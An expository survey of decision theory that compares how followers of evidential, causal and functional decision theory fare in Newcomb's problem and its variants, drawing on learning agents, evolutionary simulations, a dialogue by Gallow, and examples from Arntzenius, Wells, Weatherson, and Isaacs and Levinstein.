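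In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a simple learner that repeats whatever has been followed by the highest rewards in similar problems. Psychologists call this the law of effect. He shows that such a learner ends up following EDT, and describes the result as trivial to prove.

Suppose the learner keeps trying every act and records the average reward that followed each one. Suppose also that among the rounds in which it does act A, each state S occurs independently with probability P(S | A). By the law of large numbers, the average for A approaches V(A), the value that EDT assigns to A. In Newcomb's problem the learner's two averages approach $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so it settles on taking one box.

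The result supports EDT less than it may seem, because it depends on what the learner records. If the learner also looks inside the opaque box after each round and sorts its rewards by what was there, it will find that two-boxing paid $1,000 more whether the box was full or empty. The same history therefore supports one-boxing if the learner averages over all rounds, and two-boxing if it compares rounds with the same contents.

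Other learners take both boxes without looking at the contents. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied programs that estimate the reward of each act from experience, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will one-box, but not what the agent will do in a particular round. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 5 more in either case.

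For any value of p, one-boxing averages 10p and two-boxing averages 10p + 5. The agent's overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. She therefore does best by always one-boxing, which averages 10, and worst by always two-boxing, which averages 5. But whatever she does, her estimate for two-boxing is 5 points higher than her estimate for one-boxing. Two-boxing more often lowers both estimates equally, so if she settles on either option, it will be two-boxing.

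Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the acts with the highest estimates. If it settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it selects is optimal given that the agent follows the policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually discover that another act paid more and change its behavior. An exception is a learner that stops experimenting, which can keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay more.

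The difference from Oesterheld's result comes from what the predictor can foresee. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, facing an agent who can't randomize unpredictably. This is an ordinary learning problem in which one-boxing pays better. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments in which standard learners found the solution with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning can also favor one-boxing against the predictor that knows only p, if the learner records the average reward of each policy instead of each act.

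Bell and colleagues illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. If a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully, and other drivers don't know which it chose, careful driving may look best. If the car always drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut it off. Choosing at random measures the effect of careful driving while the car's reputation stays the same, but always driving carefully changes that reputation.

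The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts she will be. If he can predict her probability of choosing each city but not her actual choice, choosing each with equal probability is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't settle on an even mixture. Bell and colleagues found other games in which the learners' policies kept changing, so repetition doesn't always produce a long-run policy to evaluate.

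*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that avoids the trap by comparing whole policies. Where it can't assign probabilities, it assumes the worst case. Aryal and colleagues tested it on a Newcomb problem with prizes of $1 and $10, and it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 0.55, the threshold Lewis's rule gives when the small prize is a tenth of the large one. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that an EDT agent would take one box here, so the test shows an advantage only over CDT.

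### Evolving populations

Evolution can select among decision rules even if no individual learns. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes simulated populations in which followers of FDT and CDT competed. After each generation of 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, favoring high earners, and removed 1%, mostly low earners. It also picked 0.1% of the agents at random and assigned them a random type.

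In the first game, 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earned 7 each and two defectors earned 4 each. If only one player defected, she earned 10 and the other earned 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represented CDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal that identified her opponent's type with 90% accuracy.

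FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. Topper calculated that in the first generation they would earn 6.8 points per game on average, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents never cooperated and spread at the same rate as CDT agents. FDT agents began to win at around 65% accuracy.

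FDT also took over when CDT agents started with a large majority, and Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But this takeover depended heavily on the random reassignments. While FDT agents were rare, they defected even against each other, so they earned no more than CDT agents. Reassigning agents to random types pushes a lopsided population towards equal shares whatever they earn, and FDT agents started cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. Without reassignment, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at around nine to one.

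The second game was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% reliable predictor. Topper's formulas give FDT agents an average of 9,910 per round and CDT agents 1,100. In a population that began with 3,000 agents split evenly between the theories, FDT quickly took over. Topper then ran six simulations with random prizes and accuracies, and FDT dominated in three, where the lowest accuracy was 0.689. When the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too similar, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so neither group has an advantage.

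Topper hoped to settle the dispute about whether to leave the $1,000 "empirically" instead of by philosophical argument. But the simulation rewards agents for their average payoff across full and empty boxes. Causalists already accept that people who would leave the $1,000 have the higher average, but they don't conclude that leaving it is rational.

In a third game, agents tried to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. FDT agents did better at first, but Topper had programmed CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their calculations, which he concedes makes their behavior "rather shallow". Once the agents who guessed at random had nearly died out, both theories recommended guessing zero, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

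EDT did not compete in any of these games. The commenter jacob_cannell raised this objection in the discussion of *Found Paper*, a post by the gears to ascension (2023), and called CDT "obviously inferior". The effect of including EDT would probably have differed from game to game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an EDT agent who recognizes another EDT agent has much the same reason to cooperate as an FDT agent. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes both boxes and earns no more than a CDT agent. EDT's performance in a combined tournament would therefore depend on how often each game came up.

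## Which long runs can fairly be compared?

Someone who always takes one box should expect to find far more full boxes over the long run than someone who always takes both. In Gallow's 2021 dialogue, Chloe, the two-boxer, tries several ways of comparing the two players' results fairly. She settles on a measure that ignores how much money the players have and counts only what their choices add or throw away. This measure favors two-boxing, but in another game it favors the choice that leaves people poorer, and there the predictor is not solely to blame.

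### Four averages for two players

Erica, the one-boxer, judges choices by their long-run winnings. Chloe suggests that a fair comparison would put both players in each state equally often. She could instead deny that rationality has anything to do with winnings, but this seems drastic to her.

She first proposes that each state should come up as often as her credence in it, which is how CDT weights states. Erica objects that this credence depends on what Chloe expects to do. If she thinks she will take both boxes with probability t, her credence that the million is there is 0.9 − 0.8t, which could be anything from 0.9 down to 0.1. Chloe decides to use the credence she has once she has chosen. For any two acts A and B, this gives:

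> CER(B | A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(B, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × u(B, Sₙ)

CER(B | A), the "Chloe-expected return", is the average payoff that act B would earn in the long run expected by someone who does A. A determines how often each state comes up, and B determines what the player collects in each state. CER(A | A) is therefore V(A), the value that EDT assigns to A.

Newcomb's problem has four such averages:

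| | In a one-boxer's long run | In a two-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box earns | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both boxes earns | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares CER(A | A) with CER(B | B), so she sets her $900,000 against Chloe's $101,000. Chloe compares CER(A | A) with CER(B | A), so she stays within one column. She proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would earn more in the same long run. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing in either long run, so it passes this test and one-boxing fails. The test turns the complaint about unequal opportunities into a rule by holding the number of full boxes fixed in each comparison.

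Acts that pass Chloe's test are ratifiable, in the sense Bell and colleagues applied to policies. Schwarz recalls that in the early 1980s, adding a ratifiability requirement to CDT was a popular response to problems in which choosing an act reveals something relevant about its payoff.

### The door game

Erica tests the proposal on a game in which the player opens either a black door or a white door. A predictor that is 80% reliable has already left $100 behind the door it predicted the player would not open.

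Someone who always opens the black door finds the money there in 20% of rounds, so she averages $20. Over the same rounds, the white door would have averaged $80. The same holds with the colors swapped. Both choices therefore fail Chloe's test, because in each long run the other door would have earned four times as much.

Chloe could accept that the game has no rational choice, as William Harper did in 1986, but she would rather not. Erica permits either door because each averages $20 in its own long run.

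### Choosing at random

Chloe remembers wavering when she played this game. Whenever she leaned towards black, the money seemed more likely to be behind white, and vice versa. The doors looked equally good only when she thought she was equally likely to open either. She calls this point an equilibrium, and it leads her to a repair. She will evaluate strategies, which assign a probability to each act, instead of the acts themselves. A strategy is irrational if, in the long run that a player using it should expect, another strategy would earn more.

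Suppose she opens each door half the time. The money will then be behind each door half the time. In that long run, a strategy of opening the black door with probability b seems to earn:

> 0.5 × $100 × b + 0.5 × $100 × (1 − b) = $50

This doesn't depend on b, so no strategy beats the even split. Every other strategy fails the test. If she opens the black door more than half the time, for example, the money will be behind the white door more than half the time, and she would do better by always opening that one.

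Erica notices that the $50 figure mistakenly treats Chloe's choice as independent of where the money is. The predictor foresees 80% of Chloe's choices, so she finds the money in only 20% of rounds and still averages $20. Chloe wonders whether the predictor might foresee her strategy without foreseeing which door it will lead her to open, like the predictor in Bell and colleagues' experiments. Erica replies that their own game was different. They knew that whichever door a player opened, there was an 80% chance that the predictor had foreseen it. The producers also banned coins and dice, so the choice was settled in the player's brain, and the predictor had seen a scan of that brain.

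Chloe can't correct the mistake by assuming that the predictor is 80% reliable about every strategy she considers. The chance that the money is behind the black door would then be 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b), which equals 0.5 only if b is 0.5. In a long run where the money is behind each door half the time, someone who always opened the white door would find it half the time, so the predictor would be right about her only half the time. Asking how she would do in Chloe's long run therefore compares Chloe, whose choices the predictor can predict, with a player whose choices it can't.

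Erica concludes that putting both players in one long run was confused. If one is predictable, the other should be too, and this requires judging each in her own long run. Chloe instead tries to make the comparison fair by treating everyone, including herself, as unpredictable. She calculates how often each state occurs under the strategy she follows, then scores every strategy as if its acts were uncorrelated with those states. By this measure, which she calls the "unpredictable expected return", the even split does score $50.

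Several causalists hold a theory with this consequence. Gallow notes that when there are two options, Chloe's rule permits exactly the strategies that are equilibria in Brian Skyrms's "deliberational" version of CDT, which Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce also endorse.

### The envelope game

The even split does no harm in the door game, because every strategy there really averages $20. Erica then considers a game in which the choice of strategy matters. The player must take one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor predicted that the player would take Y, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

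If Chloe is sure to take X, it has only a 10% chance of holding the $100, so it is worth $10 and Y looks better. If she is sure to take Y, X is worth $90 and looks better. If she takes X with probability x, the chance that it holds the money is 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x), or 0.9 − 0.8x. The envelopes look equally good when this chance is 0.2, which happens when x is 7/8. By her rule, Chloe should therefore take X seven times in eight. In the resulting long run, every strategy has an unpredictable expected return of $20.

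What she would actually earn is lower. In the rounds when she takes X, she finds the $100 one time in ten, and in the rest she gets $20:

> 7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25

Erica takes envelope Y every time and averages $20. She asks why Chloe isn't rich. Envelope Y held $20 in every round Chloe faced, so Chloe would have earned $20 a round by always taking it. She is therefore wrong when she begins to answer that she did as well as anybody could have in that long run. Her strategy would have matched the best available only if the predictor had been unable to foresee her choices, and she knew that it could. Chloe admits this and stops looking for a single long run in which to compare everybody.

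### Wealth received and wealth created

She does not give up her original complaint, which is that Erica threw away $1,000. She now agrees to judge each player in her own long run, as Erica wanted, but not by the total each takes home. That total mixes money the predictor provided with money the player gained by choosing well. What matters to Chloe is how much a choice squanders. If A and B are the only options, the amount A squanders is:

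> CL(A) = CER(B | A) − CER(A | A)

A choice is irrational if the alternative squanders less. A negative figure means that the choice has gained the player money. The rule has these results in the three games:

| Choice | Earns on average | Alternative would have earned | Squanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem: both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
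| Door game: either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope game: X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope game: Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

The door game is no longer a problem. A player squanders $60 a round whichever door she opens, so Chloe excuses the loss as unavoidable. One-boxing squanders money needlessly, because taking both boxes would squander nothing.

Erica asks why anyone should care about money "earned" in this sense rather than the money a player has at the end. Chloe compares the players to investors. A man who inherited a fortune may be rich without having invested wisely, and to judge his investments we need to know how much he would have had if he had invested differently. Erica then suggests measuring how much each player's fortune changed. Hers rose by $1,000,000 when she chose, and Chloe's by only $1,000.

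Chloe answers with a variant of the game. The day before the choice, the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the player's bank account, which she isn't allowed to check. She then decides only whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that this is the same game in every way that matters, and says she would leave the $1,000 here too. But in this version, leaving the $1,000 doesn't change Erica's fortune, while taking it raises Chloe's by $1,000. If the two versions should be treated alike, comparing a player's fortune before and after the choice can't be the right way to measure earnings. Chloe instead compares what a player has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently, which gives the same answer in both versions.

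This counts against Erica's suggestion about how to measure earnings but not against her theory. Her original criterion is based on total winnings, including anything already in the bank, so it also treats the two versions alike. She can accept whatever definition of "earn" Chloe chooses and still deny that rational people should try to maximize earnings.

### Choosing the poorer envelope

In the envelope game, Chloe's rule requires her to take X, which pays $10 on average, even though she could have $20 for certain. Erica calls this silly and repeats her question about riches.

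Chloe replies that the question assumes that rationality always pays. On her view, the world can make rational people poor, and it does so here. Someone who takes X expects the better envelope to hold only $20 on average in the long run, while someone who takes Y expects it to hold $90 on average and leaves it behind. So Chloe answers Erica's taunt by asking, "if you're so smart, why'd you lose so much money?"

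Neither persuades the other, and Erica still claims credit for the million in her own box. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 didn't cause the million to be there, but thinks it is enough that her choice was evidence that it was.

The result in the envelope game is harder for Chloe to defend than two-boxing was. A two-boxer can say that one-boxing would have left her $1,000 poorer. Someone who takes X is poorer on average than people who take Y, and also poorer than she would have been if she had taken Y. She rarely finds $100 because of the predictor, but she chose to turn down the $20. Her only defense is that taking Y would have meant forgoing even more.

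Raising the guaranteed sum makes the problem worse. If Y contains g dollars, taking X squanders g − 10 and taking Y squanders 90 − g, so the rule requires taking X whenever g is below $50. With $49 in Y, people who follow the rule average $10, while those who break it get $49 every time. Even a committed two-boxer might hesitate to call the rule-breakers irrational.

Ordinary CDT is not clearly better off. A player who has no idea which envelope she will take gives X a 50% chance of holding the $100, so CDT values X at $50 and recommends taking it. Once she is more than 7/8 sure that she will follow this advice, CDT recommends Y instead. Chloe's last rule at least gives the same advice whatever the player expects to do. It is also closely related to the mixed strategy that Chloe abandoned. In a 2019 draft of the dialogue, Gallow remarked that the act that squanders less has the higher probability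 in equilibrium. In the envelope game, X's equilibrium probability is 7/8, which is the $70 that Y squanders divided by the $80 that the two acts squander in total.

### Is this an improvement on causal decision theory?

Gallow defends Chloe's last rule as a revision of CDT in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. He argues that an act can carry two kinds of news: news about what the world has already provided, and news about how much the act will improve on that. EDT counts both kinds and CDT ignores both, but Gallow thinks a rational agent should count only the news about improvement.

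Gallow applies this to a lopsided version of Death in Damascus. Death tends to guess Damascus, so he is there 90% of the time if the agent goes to Damascus, but he is in Aleppo only 60% of the time if she goes to Aleppo. If she goes to Aleppo, she has a 40% chance of surviving and would have had a 60% chance in Damascus. If she goes to Damascus, she has a 10% chance and would have had a 90% chance in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo loses her 20 percentage points and going to Damascus loses her 80, so Gallow recommends Aleppo. CDT recommends it only while she is less than 80% confident that she will go there. Gallow finds this change in CDT's advice disturbing because the agent could have predicted it, and her decision gives her no information that she couldn't have taken into account beforehand.

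EDT also recommends Aleppo, since a 40% chance of surviving is better than 10%. So this example supports the rule against CDT, but it doesn't show that squandered wealth is a better measure than total wealth. To show that, Gallow relies on cases like Newcomb's problem, where he assumes that two-boxing is rational.

With more than two options, the rule needs an addition. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R, of which the player may take one. If the predictor predicted P, it put $50 in R. If it predicted Q, it put $150 in P, and if it predicted R, it put $100 in Q. The predictor is right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to have made either wrong prediction. When Gallow compares the boxes two at a time by how much each choice squanders, P beats Q by $115, Q beats R by $80, and R beats P by $15, so the preferences form a circle. The philosopher David Barnett, who arrived at the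 same rule for two options, recognizes that his theory allows such circles. Gallow considers them irrational and drops the weakest preference, R over P, so he recommends P.

Gallow acknowledges that in unusual cases, his full theory favors an act that does worse than some alternative in every state. This is surprising because the theory grew out of the causalist's case for two-boxing, and one-boxing also does worse than two-boxing in every state. He argues that the dominated act seems rational in those cases.

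Spencer (2023) raises a different objection in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*. He takes it to be a platitude that people may always choose an option they know to be their best, and argues that rules like Gallow's conflict with it. Gallow illustrates the conflict in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*. Amelia must take envelope a or envelope b. If the predictor foresaw a, it put $1 in a, and if it foresaw b, it put $2 in b. The other envelope is empty, and Amelia is certain that the prediction was correct. If she knows that she will take a, she also knows that a holds $1 and b is empty, so a is better. But the rule still requires b, because taking b gains $2 over the alternative and taking a gains only $1.

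Gallow accepts that his rule has this consequence, but replies that CDT has it too. Suppose c pays $1 if it was predicted, d pays $1,000 if it was predicted, and the agent is 99.9% confident, and in fact knows, that she will take c. She therefore knows that c is better. Yet CDT values c at $0.999 and d at 0.001 × $1,000 = $1, so it requires d. He concludes that the platitude is false. Knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error, and it can be sensible to buy insurance even if you know you won't need it.

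Amelia's game also raises a problem for Chloe's reasoning for the rule. Amelia collects all the money on offer whichever envelope she takes. The rule favors b only because the predictor leaves $2 for people who take b and $1 for people who take a. Chloe had insisted that a richer long run shouldn't count in a player's favor, but here it does. Gallow can reply that Amelia creates the $2 by taking b, since nobody would have collected it otherwise, but the predictor put it there before she chose, just as it put the million in Erica's box.

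## Does evidential decision theory ever end up poorer?

In some games, people who follow EDT can expect to end up poorer than people who ignore it, even though evidentialists ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. In these games, the agent receives evidence before she chooses, or can pay to block or distort it. Evidentialists can reply that a fair average covers only people who have the same evidence, and EDT usually does better on that average. This reply is weak for a game from 2024, in which EDT does better only if the average counts some people twice.

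### Betting on baseball

An early example comes from Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must take one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win, but not which team will.

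A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. But the Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so she averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game.

Her bet can't influence the game, so CDT weights each payoff by her credence in that result. If she is still 90% confident in the Yankees after hearing the message, betting on them is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. So a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents per game on average.

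The ranking reverses if the rounds are split up by message. Over 100 games, the two bettors can expect these results:

| | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Hears "you will win" | 90 games at +$1 | 10 games at +$2 |
| Hears "you will lose" | 10 games at −$2 | 90 games at −$1 |
| Average over all games | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

After either message, the Red Sox bettor does better by $1. Her overall average is lower because she hears the good message far less often. The overall average also reversed the ranking within each row in Newcomb's problem. There, causalists wanted to compare people within rows and evidentialists wanted to use the overall average, whereas here each side prefers the comparison the other used in Newcomb's problem.

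Causalists can defend the change by pointing out that both bettors face the same mixture of games. The Yankees win 90% of the time for each of them, whereas one-boxers find more full boxes than two-boxers do. The bettors get different messages only because they bet differently. Evidentialists can reply that the agent knows the message when she bets but doesn't know what is in the opaque box.

### Is the example coherent?

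Ahmed and Price (2012) replied to Arntzenius with two objections. The first was that his example is incoherent. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, cite their critique and agree that predictions about whether a bet will win are odd. Such a prediction depends on both the game and the bettor's choice, so what she learns about the game from it depends on what she expects to do.

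If she thinks she is equally likely to make either bet, the message gives her no evidence about the game, and she remains 90% confident in the Yankees. According to Wells, Arntzenius acknowledges in a footnote that CDT's advice depends on her having no beliefs about which bet she will make. But suppose she knows that she follows CDT and is 95% sure that she will bet on the Yankees. If the predictor then says that she will lose, her credence in a Yankees win falls to about 0.32. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees only if this credence is above 2/3, so it now recommends the Red Sox. But once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she can infer from the prediction that the Yankees will probably win, and CDT recommends the Yankees again.

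Wells proves that a causalist who expects to follow her own theory can't also expect to bet on the Yankees every time she hears that she will lose. She also can't settle on betting on the Yankees when she hears that she will win and on the Red Sox when she hears that she will lose. In a game that the Red Sox are going to win, her bet would then make either message false, so a perfect predictor couldn't give her either one.

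The problem affects only CDT's side of the comparison. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox after either message, so the predictor can always tell her the truth, and she still loses 70 cents per game. The example therefore shows that she does worse than someone who bets on the Yankees whatever the message, but not that a follower of CDT would bet that way. An updateless agent would, because always betting on the Yankees is the best policy before any message arrives.

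Wells also considers a version in which the agent can pay a fee before the series to silence the predictor. A follower of EDT would pay up to $1.40 per game for this, the difference between losing 70 cents and gaining 70 cents. But a follower of CDT who foresees her own wavering also pays the fee and ends up no richer.

### Which average uses the evidence at hand?

Ahmed and Price's other objection, which Wells accepts, is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Before the message arrives, the agent expects Yankees bets to do better, and EDT would recommend them if she had to bet then. Afterwards, she expects Red Sox bets to do better, and EDT recommends those. Arntzenius gets −$0.70 by combining EDT's advice after the message with the average the agent expected before it.

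This answers the charge that EDT recommends a foreseeably worse option, if "foreseeably worse" means worse given the agent's evidence when she chooses. Schwarz grants that it does, but objects that judging theories by that standard assumes EDT is correct. He makes the same objection about the transparent boxes.

The baseball bets support his point, because CDT uses the available evidence too. Suppose the agent has heard that she will lose and has no idea which bet she will make. EDT assumes that whichever bet she makes will lose, so it picks the one with the smaller loss. CDT assumes that one of the two bets will win, probably the one on the Yankees. The theories differ because EDT also treats the bet itself as evidence about the game. An evidentialist can therefore use the objection to defend EDT, but it gives a causalist no reason to stop using the average over all rounds.

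It also leaves a different complaint unanswered. Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and argues that standard EDT violates this principle. Before each game, a follower of EDT hopes she will bet on the Yankees, yet she knows she will want to bet on the Red Sox whatever she hears. Saying that she should judge each bet by her evidence at the time doesn't answer the complaint, which is that her later preference conflicts with her earlier one. Arntzenius doesn't recommend standard CDT instead, because he thinks its unstable advice is a real problem. He develops a theory about deliberation to avoid it.

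### Paying not to see a light

Wells designed a game to avoid the weaknesses of the baseball example. It adds a predictor and a light to his coin-toss game, in which the player either buys a box for $3,000 or takes it for free. The box holds either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. After the coin toss determines the box's contents, the predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor predicted that she would take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor predicted that she would buy it. Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to decide whether the light is on. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

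With a perfect predictor, EDT values the two choices as follows, leaving out the $2,000 fee:

| What the player knows | Buying the box | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the light | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| The light is on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw it, and the light would then be off if the box held the invoice. Since the light is on, the box holds the check, and she gains $3,000 after paying for it. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice. Similar reasoning favors buying when the light is off.

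Eva, who follows EDT, therefore knows that if she looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average. She prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light and takes the box for free either way, because buying it always costs an extra $3,000. She gains $1,000 on average.

Avoiding free information doesn't always leave EDT's followers poorer. Wells also describes a Newcomb problem in which the player can look inside the opaque box or pay a fee to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 not to look. If the fee is any lower than that, she still ends up richer than a follower of CDT, because the predictor usually puts the million in her box. In the game with the light, by contrast, the predictor has no influence on what is in the box,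 and a fair coin gives both players the same chances. CDT's advice in that game is also stable, because taking the box for free is better whatever the player expects to do.

An evidentialist could say that Eva's problem is that she can't commit herself in advance. If she could give a proxy written instructions to look at the light and then take the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would earn as much as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't commit herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse than Casey.

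In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's. He derives four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two players have different evidence from the start, because Eva knows she will follow EDT later and Casey knows she will follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein also conclude that Wells's players don't face the same problem.

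The figures partly support Ahmed. Both theories recommend paying the fee if the player expects to buy the box after looking, and neither recommends paying it if she expects to take the box for free. Weatherson notes that even a causalist would pay if she thought she was about to become an evidentialist. Among players who have seen the light, those who buy the box average about $333 more than those who don't, whether the light is on or off.

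But the buyers' advantage comes from what is in their boxes. When the light is on, all of them have the check, while only two-thirds of those who take the box for free do. Each buyer would have been $3,000 richer if she hadn't paid. Ahmed himself says that EDT's followers typically have better opportunities in his four problems, so a causalist can dismiss their higher averages for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem.

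Weatherson answers that the complaint about different evidence would also undermine the evidentialists' own argument, because followers of the two theories have different beliefs about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed's reply shows that EDT's advice is defensible at each stage, but Eva still pays $2,000 to stop herself from following that advice later.

### A signal that gives the game away

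Weatherson's own example doesn't depend on what the players expect to do at a later stage. A fair coin lands, and the player sees the result but the predictor doesn't. The player then announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says Up | 40 | 400 |
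| Heads, player says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the predictor forecasts the player's whole strategy with near-perfect accuracy. If it expects her to say the same thing however the coin lands, her announcement gives it no information and it guesses at random. It also guesses at random if she announces something it hadn't predicted for either result.

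After heads, every theory recommends Up, which pays at least 40 when Down pays nothing. The theories differ only after tails, where the player's expected payoffs are:

| After tails | Predictor expected Up | Predictor expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Player says Up | 34 | 40 |
| Player says Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT compares the two cases in which the forecast is right, 34 for Up and 44 for Down, and recommends Down. The player's announcement then reveals the coin, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's rule compares how much each option gains over the alternative when the predictor expected it, which is 12 for Up and 4 for Down, so it recommends Up. The predictor then has to guess at random every time, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

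Not every version of CDT shares this success. Weatherson lists several that give different answers in such cases. One recommends the same choice as EDT, another permits either choice after tails, and a third gives an answer that depends on what the player first thought she would do.

EDT's followers fall behind only after heads. After tails, they are ahead of Gallow's followers, with 44 against 34. After heads, both groups say Up, but EDT's followers get 40 while Gallow's average 220. Both groups know the same thing about the coin and make the same choice, and their payoffs differ only because the predictor knows what they would have said after tails. An evidentialist can protest, much as a causalist does about an empty opaque box, that she chose correctly after heads and the predictor simply treated her worse.

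Weatherson uses the game to show that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to average riches. He doesn't claim that it refutes EDT. He shows how arbitrary the appeal can be by changing the payoff of 400. If it were between 0 and 60, both theories would give the same advice as before, but EDT's followers would have the higher average. Which theory's followers end up richer therefore depends on a number that affects only the part of the game where the theories agree. Someone choosing a complete strategy in advance would care about that number, and Weatherson says his argument doesn't apply to theories that evaluate choices that way.

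### Paying for extra bad news

In Isaacs and Levinstein's example, which needs no predictor, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. Before he finds out, he sees a red or green light in each of two rounds. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if they are going to torture him and a 10% chance if they are going to free him. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

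Paying can't change how the coin landed, and both CDT and FDT tell John to keep his dollar. EDT tells him to pay. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the kidnappers will torture him. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it earlier, or he may have seen a green light in the first round. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that he should then be about 86.7% confident that he will be tortured. If he dislikes torture enough, this better news is worth a dollar to him.

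The calculation is easier to follow with 200 people in John's position, 100 of whom the kidnappers will torture:

| | If nobody pays | If everyone who sees red pays |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by the 100 torture victims | 180 | 189 |
| Red lights seen by the 100 who go free | 20 | 29 |
| Victims' share of the red lights | 90% | 86.7% |
| Average cost per person | $0 | $1.09 |

Paying adds nine red lights to each group, which makes a red light a weaker sign of torture. The kidnappers still torture 100 people, and the payers are poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-forecasting company to send extra false warnings so that each warning is less worrying.

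Evidentialists could give their usual reply and compare only people with the same evidence, namely those who see red. This comparison can count either occasions or people. If people pay, torture victims account for a smaller share of the occasions on which somebody sees red. But the kidnappers torture about 84% of the people who see red at least once, whether or not those people pay. The reply therefore helps EDT only if we count occasions, which means counting twice anybody who sees two red lights. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers take home more money, whereas here people who pay gain only a more hopeful belief.

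Whether John should pay according to EDT depends on how he should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one view, when he sees red he learns only that he sees red in at least one round. His credence in torture is then the same whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this difficulty by adding a second coin toss that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and they argue that the 90% and 86.7% figures hold on all the major views. They also suggest replacing the memory loss with twins who are sure to make the same choice.

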